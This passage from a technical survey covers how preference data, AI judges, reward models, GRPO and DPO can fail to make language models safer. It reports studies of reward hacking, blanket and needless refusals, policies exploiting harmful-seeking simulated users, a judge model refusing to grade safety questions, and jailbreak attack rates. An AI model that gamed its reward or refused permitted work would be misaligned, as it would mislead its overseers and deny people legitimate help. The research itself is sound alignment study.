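where $\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)$ is the mean of $\mathrm{WR}(i,i)$ and $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$. The score is the proportion by which a judge rates its own student above the average of the two judges' ratings, averaged over both students. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

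With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. A score near zero does not prove that the judges are unbiased, because the formula compares them only with each other and would not detect a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share.

Leakage weakened as the generator and judge became less closely related. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, the leakage score was 23.6% when the same models generated the data and judged the students, 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from a different series in the same family. In a separate test, where the generator had been fine-tuned on the judge's output, the score was about 20%. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage roughly in proportion,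 with no safe threshold.

Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the student imitates the generator's answers. With DPO, the score was only 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pairwise training, but in their DPO experiment GPT-4o and Gemini also had a different role, as they only labelled which of two UltraFeedback answers was better. A labeller's preferences may pass into the student less easily than those of the model that writes the answers.

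A generator's traits are detectable in its students. A small BERT classifier could tell which of the three models a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting had nearly as large an effect. The rewriting model may have left its own style on every answer, so it is unclear how much style and formatting each contributed.

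All these measurements used general benchmarks, so extending them to safety labels is an inference. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on more subjective ones. Safety judges' disagreement over advice suggests that many questions about harm are subjective too. If one model labels safety data and a closely related model later grades the trained policy, the grade could rise because the two models have similar preferences, without any reduction in harm.

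### Errors that a jury can and cannot average out

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built three juries from their judges. The best had only three members: Command R Plus, which was barely affected by apologies, and Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had position biases of similar size in opposite directions. This jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than the individual judges generally were, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. But it remained sensitive to position and apologies. The members' scores suggest that apologies still worked because Llama and Claude both favoured them and could outvote Command R Plus.

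The value of adding judges depends on whether their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information as a panel of $n$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The effective number of judges is $n$ when the errors are uncorrelated, but when the correlation is positive it cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$, however many judges are added. The same limit would apply to an ensemble of reward models with correlated errors.

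On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.37 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.67. Individually, the three matched the dataset's preferred answer 71% of the time on average. A majority vote would have matched it about 80% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it did so only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single model.

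Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the dataset, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, so the 71% may not measure judgement of harm alone. Still, other studies find similar dependence between judges on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using models from different families did not make the judges independent, at least when they shared a prompt. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the majority vote's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF from 67.3% to 71.3%.

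Averaging verdicts across judges works well against random errors. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated a run with identical settings, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the models' overall win rates moved by less than a point. Position bias largely cancels if each judge sees the answers in both orders. Preference leakage should weaken when most of the jury is unrelated to the generator, but it would persist if the whole jury came from the generator's model family.

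The bias towards apologies is much harder to remove, because nine of the 11 judges shared it. A jury of guard models would probably also keep the refusal shortcut, because all seven guards that Feng and colleagues repaired had it to some degree. Where judges define safety differently, as they do for financial advice, a vote only selects the definition that most of them use.

Many developers keep only the pairs on which most judges agree. This filter discards pairs where the judges' errors differ and keeps those where they share a mistake. Hossain and colleagues trained small models with DPO on filtered data that still contained wrong labels. Once wrong labels reached 20%, the implicit reward separated chosen from rejected answers less clearly on new pairs, although any change in how often it ranked them correctly was within the margin of error.

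Mistakes that judges share harm a reward model more than random mistakes do. If most judges make the same error whenever an answer contains an apology, the model can learn that pattern during training.

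## How reinforcement learning exploits a safety reward model

The policy keeps generating new answers during reinforcement learning, so a reward model error that barely mattered on the original preference pairs can determine what the policy learns.

### One round of training

A round begins with the policy writing several answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the score $r_i$ into an advantage:

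$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the reward model has learned the toy reward $(1, 0)$, which scores generator A's style and ignores harm. If all the answers in a group have the same style, they get the same score, and the policy learns nothing from them even if only some are harmful. If just one answer has A's style, it alone gets a positive advantage, even if it is the only harmful one.

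A reward model can reward a style only if the policy sometimes produces it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this limit a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 models against an AI judge that predicted user satisfaction. Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement to do harmful things. The buffer did not grow reliably with model size. Larger models exploited these users less in a therapy setting (rank correlation of −0.84) but more in a general advice setting (+0.81).

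Presumably, if a small policy never writes like GPT-4o, reinforcement learning would not teach it that style even when the style earns a reward, whereas DPO could train it directly on GPT-4o's answers. A policy with some safety training already writes refusals, so reinforcement learning would quickly make them more frequent if refusing earned a reward.

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, it produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. On the two tasks that used preference pairs, summarising Reddit posts and dialogue, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when scoring the same 16 answers, two models with different pretraining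 seeds gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. The researchers also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning on summarisation, and it fell further as training went on. High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model will remain accurate during reinforcement learning.

### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

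They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

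The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. For best-of-$n$, the divergence has an exact formula:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, this is $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), so $d$ is about 2.43. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$, or 25 nats. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score would not see the gold score decline.

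Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, which then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot by itself explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, only more slowly. The decline must involve something else, such as a different kind of noise or a systematic error. A source cue would be a systematic error because it raises the proxy score of every answer in the favoured style.

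These experiments used GPT-3 models and general instructions, not safety data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, obeys

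$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so each additional comparison helps less than the one before.

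The formula implies that developers should increase the KL budget only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

More data helps in this model because the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If the labels instead follow a source cue, more pairs of the same kind would presumably strengthen the reward model's reliance on that cue.

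### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't ensure that the move makes the policy safer. Under the toy reward $(1, 0)$ with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer in A's style by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before rescaling. If the reference policy wrote in A's style 1% of the time, the trained policy does so more than 99% of the time. Yet the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 4.6 nats, less than picking the best of 1,000 answers would produce.

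Among answers in A's style, the ratio of harmful to harmless answers is the same as in the reference policy. The proxy reward is now almost at its maximum, but the policy is safer only if the reference policy's answers in A's style already tended to be safer than its other answers.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, a stronger penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score.

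The penalty has another weakness when other models wrote the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it keeps the policy close to its reference model, whose answers may differ from those the reward model was trained on. If GPT-4o and several open models wrote the training answers, a policy can stay near its starting point and still write answers unlike any of theirs. A stronger penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors on those answers.

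### Ensembles and shared errors

One reward model may overrate an answer by chance while another, trained separately, does not. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can combine the scores by taking their mean or median, or by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to penalise answers on which the models disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tune ensemble, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in the random seed used for preference training. In a pretrain ensemble, the members are pretrained separately, which takes more compute but makes their errors more varied. The researchers used each ensemble and a single reward model to pick the best of several summaries, then compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The pretrain ensemble's picks won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3%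 for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

*UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less compute, including a shared network with several output layers, small trainable adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models. These designs generally start from one pretrained model, so they lack the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

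Even pretrain ensembles failed when their members shared an error. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, the average summary doubled in length. Disagreement between members helps detect errors on answers close to the training data, but on answers far from it, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

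A single model wrote the answers in the dialogue data, so this kind of exploitation does not require several generators. Lists were also not visibly more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, so checking for that difference would not have predicted the problem.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when trained on multi-model data. If model A's answers always win, every ensemble member trained on those pairs is likely to learn to reward A's style, whatever its random seed. The members would then agree on a high score for a harmful answer in that style, and a penalty for disagreement would have no effect. Correcting the error requires different data or a method that targets the shortcut, such as reward auditing or an information bottleneck, which restricts the information the reward model can use.

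This is an inference from how ensembles work. None of these reinforcement learning studies trains one explicit reward model on single-model safety data and another on multi-model safety data, then compares the resulting policies. They also don't show whether ensemble members trained on different generators' answers would avoid sharing a source cue.

### Blanket refusal

A refusal usually scores well for harmlessness, even when the request is innocent. A policy trained only for harmlessness can therefore raise its score by refusing everything.

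The KL penalty does little to stop a model that already refuses fairly often from learning to refuse every time. If the reference model refuses a prompt with probability $q$, a policy that always refuses it, using the same mix of refusals, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from the reference model. For $q = 0.1$, that is 2.3 nats, so at a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty for always refusing is only 0.23 units of reward.

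Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's and OpenAI's preference data. Their f-GRPO method modifies GRPO so that the update estimates an f-divergence between answers with above-average and below-average rewards. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. A hybrid version weights this loss equally with a loss on fixed preference pairs.

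| Method | Attack success, GCG (7B) | Attack success, SALAD (7B) | Overall score (7B) | Overall score (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2% | 66.5% | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO, reward only | 41.6% | 35.5% | 47.7 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.0% | 4.8% | 66.3 | 55.4 |
| Preference pairs only | 1.2% | 8.8% | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 37.2% | 78.9% | 42.7 | 30.3 |

GCG adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, and SALAD is a safety benchmark. The overall score averages measures of robustness and general ability. The middle three rows use the reverse KL divergence, which gave the hybrid its best overall score at both sizes.

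Haldar and colleagues found that the hybrid beat reward-only f-GRPO at both model sizes for all six divergences they tested, but preference pairs alone did about as well. Averaged over the six divergences, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.9 with the hybrid and 58.3 with preference pairs only, while the smaller model scored 47.2 and 48.4. Most of the improvement over reward-only training therefore seems to come from the preference pairs. Those pairs came from a dataset of compliance and refusal examples, not from the data behind the reward model, so the comparison changes the data as well as the method.

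The evidence for blanket refusal is weaker than the evidence for poor performance. Haldar and colleagues show a 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO model refusing to explain how recycling can reduce a person's carbon footprint, but they do not report how often it refused harmless requests. Most GCG attacks also succeeded against the larger GRPO model, so training had not taught it to refuse everything.

### Changing the reward for refusal

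Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show more directly how a reward can encourage refusal. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to decide whether to answer a question about an image. Hand-written rules supplied the reward, so applying the results to a learned reward model is an inference. The rules gave these scores:

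| Input | First reward: refuse / answer | Second reward: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

Under the first reward, refusing an ambiguous request always scores higher than answering it. The training set with ambiguous examples had 401 benign, 245 risky and 260 ambiguous inputs. On that mix, a policy that refused everything would average 0.72 points per input, while one that answered everything would average almost zero. Under the second reward, answering everything scores slightly higher than refusing everything.

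Yao and colleagues had a larger Qwen model judge how often the trained models hacked the reward, including through needless refusals, stock refusals and irrelevant answers. When training and testing included ambiguous inputs, the 2-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 48.1% under the first reward to 30.6% under the second, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 39.3% to 19.9%.

The new refusal scores may not account for all of this improvement, because the second reward also halved the weight of the scores in the table and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. Those added points directly reward useful answers to benign questions.

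Ambiguous examples were not the only cause of hacking, since the smallest model still had a hacking rate of 42.6% under the first reward when neither training nor testing included any. One possible reason is that the penalty for a mistake on a risky input is twice that for a mistake on a benign one, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that an input is risky exceeds one in three. In that training set, 36% of the inputs were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have earned more by refusing every input.

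Larger models hacked the reward less, but under the first reward the judge still scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers below those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A third reward added points for naming objects in the image, to encourage the model to look at it. The hacking rate was higher than under the second reward at every model size, because a model could earn the points by mentioning objects without using them in its answer.

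A learned reward model could create the same incentive without anyone specifying it. If labellers usually prefer refusals on borderline requests, the reward model may score a refusal above a careful answer, and reinforcement learning would push the policy towards refusing all such requests.

### Competing rewards

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) try to reduce over-refusal by rewarding a model's reasoning and its final answer separately. On harmful prompts, the reasoning gets a higher reward when a moderation model rates it as more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer gets a higher reward when the same moderation model rates it as safer. They want the model to explore the harmful reading of a request before deciding whether it needs to refuse.

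On harmless prompts, the output receives a helpfulness score, which is the average of ratings from a general reward model and a GPT-5-mini judge that checks for refusals. Kim and Kumar include these prompts because training on harmful prompts alone could make the model refuse everything.

The first version added the reasoning and answer rewards together and applied the total to the whole output. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. The next version skipped outputs whose answers were already as safe as possible. This made the reasoning less harmful, even though the reward favored harmful reasoning, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model. The version that worked calculated a separate GRPO advantage for each part, so the reasoning reward affected only the reasoning and the safety reward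 only the answer.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model trained with the combined reward scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for its answers scored 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean, so a model that resisted every attack but refused every harmless prompt would still score 0.71. The score alone doesn't show how much of SEAR's advantage comes from fewer refusals.

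SEAR was also somewhat harder to manipulate through its reasoning. When Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's answers averaged a safety score of 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers.

Training SEAR takes a lot of computation because it samples eight outputs per prompt and uses outside models to score them. Competing rewards can also make training unstable, so Kim and Kumar trained four separate models and averaged their weights. They did the same for the versions they compared with SEAR. The moderation model supplies both the reasoning and answer rewards on harmful prompts, so the policy could still exploit that model's failures to recognise harmful answers. SEAR is also designed to produce harmful reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users. In one example, it works through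 a blackmail plan before refusing to help.

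## How direct preference optimization can succeed on its loss and fail on safety

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the policy can't find new high-scoring answers by trial and error as it does in reinforcement learning. The DPO loss can still fall without the policy becoming safer, because it measures only how training has changed the relative probability of the two answers in each pair. A change in style can lower the loss. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, or while the policy keeps writing something different from either.

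### How style can use up the gradient

For a single pair, let the margin $m$ be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

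Pairs with wide margins contribute so little because of the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is ½ at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires the chosen answer's log-probability to rise by 50 nats relative to the rejected answer's, which multiplies the relative odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. If the whole change falls on a chosen answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), it averages 0.25 nats a token, making each token about 28% more likely. Learning another model's usual openings, sentence lengths and list formats could produce a change that large without changing which requests the policy refuses.

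At a margin of 5, a pair's gradient weight is about 0.007, or one seventy-fifth of its starting value. The weight scales the pair's whole gradient, so any remaining training signal about harm shrinks too. This saturation should be worst when one generator always wins, because style then orders every pair correctly. In a ranked pool, some winners lack the favoured style. A pair with such a winner and a margin of −5 has a weight above 0.99, so it continues to train the model against relying on style.

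This argument follows from the formula, and nobody has measured how much of the lost gradient concerned harm. It fits the results Wang and colleagues got when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, where the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps while attack success stayed high. But they trained with RMSprop, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so partly offsets any shrinkage that affects all pairs alike.

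Removing the weight is not a remedy, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it. SLiC, a related method, also has no gradient once the margin exceeds 1, which takes only 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. IPO, another related method, uses a squared loss that pulls the margin towards 1 and pushes it back if it overshoots. With either method, style could supply the entire margin.

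### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared DPO, SLiC and IPO on summarising Reddit posts, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty weights for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

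For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference. With a weak penalty, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately. Policies trained with IPO declined least, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

Among models of the same size, the win rate was not related to either the training loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have had no reason to expect the best summaries from it.

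An answer's length predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference. The researchers hypothesise that training relies more on simple features when the model's capacity or KL budget is limited. If the same holds for safety data, a stronger KL penalty could make a policy depend more on an obvious cue to an answer's source. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation, so length was not the only feature involved.

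One cause is that a preference dataset labels only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 40%, the rejected answer 40%, and all other answers combined 20%. Training could change these probabilities to 64%, 16% and 20%, or to 4%, 1% and 95%. Both resulting policies make the chosen answer four times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss, but the second nearly always writes an answer that nobody labelled.

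Training can actually move in that direction. When the researchers trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree, all three methods shifted substantial probability to paths not in the data.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers' average log-probability falls along with the loss. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

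In the experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After the model was fine-tuned on the preferred words, each of ten runs applied DPO to a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
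|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "no"; "Yes" |

When the two words were opposites, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

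A language model represents the text so far as a hidden vector and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In an invented example with two dimensions, negation and emphasis, let "No" be $(1, 0)$, "Never" $(1.2, 1)$ and "Yes" $(-1, 0)$, so that "No" minus "Never" is $(-0.2, -1)$. Adding this difference to the hidden vector lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. The loss improves because "No" gains on "Never", even though "Yes" gains on both. This happens because the subtraction cancels most of the negation that "No" and "Never" share.

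With longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden vectors at each token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H^-$ their sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall further. The theory simplifies a good deal by treating hidden vectors as parameters that training can set freely, but the score worked well in practice. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, and the sets with higher scores always produced more displacement. In the sets with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits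 needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

### Safety training that reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. Gemma and Llama already had some safety training, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

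DPO made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training data contained no examples of helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the drop. Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs in which neither was.

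This failure is the reverse of the source-cue problem, because the two answers were so similar that training the model to make the rejected refusal less likely also made the chosen one less likely. Drawing both answers from one model removes source cues but makes pairs this similar more common.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on their own answers, but this gave them their lowest attack success, possibly because they paired the best and worst of several answers. That should produce fewer pairs of near-identical refusals than sampling only two. Pairs that hardly differ in safety can also make a model refuse more rather than less, as they did in the AIDSAFE experiment.

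Razin and colleagues address this by discarding pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

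The filter could be a problem with multi-model data because it might select the pairs with the strongest source cues. It keeps the pairs whose answers the model represents most differently, and answers from two generators may differ mainly in style. This is an inference, as Razin and colleagues filtered only single-model data. They did train on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from a mixture of base and safety-trained models. Those pairs caused no displacement, but the experiment was not designed to detect source cues.

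### How later work treats displacement

A falling probability for the chosen answer is not always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers before DPO begins. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains, the average log-ratio for those answers is then approximately the negative of a KL divergence, so almost any movement away from the reference lowers it. In the paper's summarisation experiments, the win rate first improved as the chosen answers' probability fell, then later declined. This fall is dangerous when the probability moves to harmful answers, and the log-probabilities of the chosen answers cannot show whether that has happened.

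Later papers disagree about whether to discard similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave better results than keeping 50% on both reported measures, so heavy filtering seems to have discarded useful data. Calculating the scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that similar pairs can carry useful information, but that a margin-based loss extracts it poorly. Neither paper contradicts the safety experiment, because general preference data contains fewer pairs of near-identical refusals.

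Other work looks beyond the similarity of the two answers. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on one pair also changed the probability of related answers in other pairs. With many pairs, these effects interfere and may lower the probability of a chosen answer even if it differs clearly from the rejected one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) draws on earlier analysis showing that DPO depends heavily on the fine-tuned starting model and tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer more readily than it raises that of the chosen one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence in the training objective and reports less displacement and overoptimisation than DPO. Its main experiment used Reddit summaries, so the method's effect on refusals is unknown.

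### Scoring a refusal and writing one

Even when the chosen answer becomes more likely, the policy may never produce it. DPO computes an answer's probability one token at a time, given the answer's own earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. When the policy generates an answer, it has to choose the first token itself. If it still begins by complying, what it learned about the later words of a refusal has no effect.

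Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried DPO three times across two generations of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters, and it never stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, on the first-generation model, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. After 153 steps, the average margin was 1.03 and the implicit reward ranked the refusal higher in almost every training pair. The model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers to four of the training prompts did not change either.

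A high implicit reward on refusals is compatible with a model that rarely refuses. The chosen answers had an average implicit reward of 0.85 with $\beta = 0.1$, so their log-probability had risen by an average of 8.5 nats, making them about 5,000 times more likely. If a refusal is 50 tokens long and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 19% more likely. A refusal's opening word that had a 1% chance would then have a 1.2% chance, and the model would still nearly always comply.

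The test used only sixteen prompts, so zero refusals would still be compatible with a true refusal rate of nearly one in five. The other two attempts used pairs from existing datasets, including one with about 28,400 pairs, and also failed. All three attempts were on small models from one family, so larger models may respond differently.

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals did work. It directly raises the probability of each word in a refusal, including the first. The final second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Its training mix contained 1,539 refusals as well as helpful answers and general data. In an earlier version, general data made up only 10.6% of the mix, and the model refused half of 34 harmless requests. The fine-tuning and DPO runs used different data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came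 from the change of method.

Menezes and colleagues also found a fault in their evaluation. They used Claude to grade answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general test of chat models, and Claude refused to grade two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The interface returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the software dropped those questions and averaged the other four. Eight earlier reports from the project had the same unnoticed gap. The refusal counts from the DPO test do not depend on these grades, but a developer relying on the average would not have known that a third of the safety questions were missing.

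Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, states the general problem as a bound. Let $R_{\text{gen}}$ be the average harm of the answers a model writes and $R_{\text{disc}}$ the average harm of a fixed set of answers to the same prompts. If harm ranges from 0 to $L_{\max}$, then

$$|R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{disc}}| \le 2L_{\max}\,\text{TV}(P_\theta, Q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model's distribution $P_\theta$ and the dataset's distribution $Q$ give to any set of prompts and answers. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When harm is scored as 0 or 1, the bound is useless once the distance reaches ½. A model that always complies and a dataset of refusals have a distance of 1, so a harmless dataset guarantees nothing about the model. Razeghi's result is theoretical, but it explains why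 a developer has to test the model's own answers.

### Accurate on test pairs, unsafe on new requests

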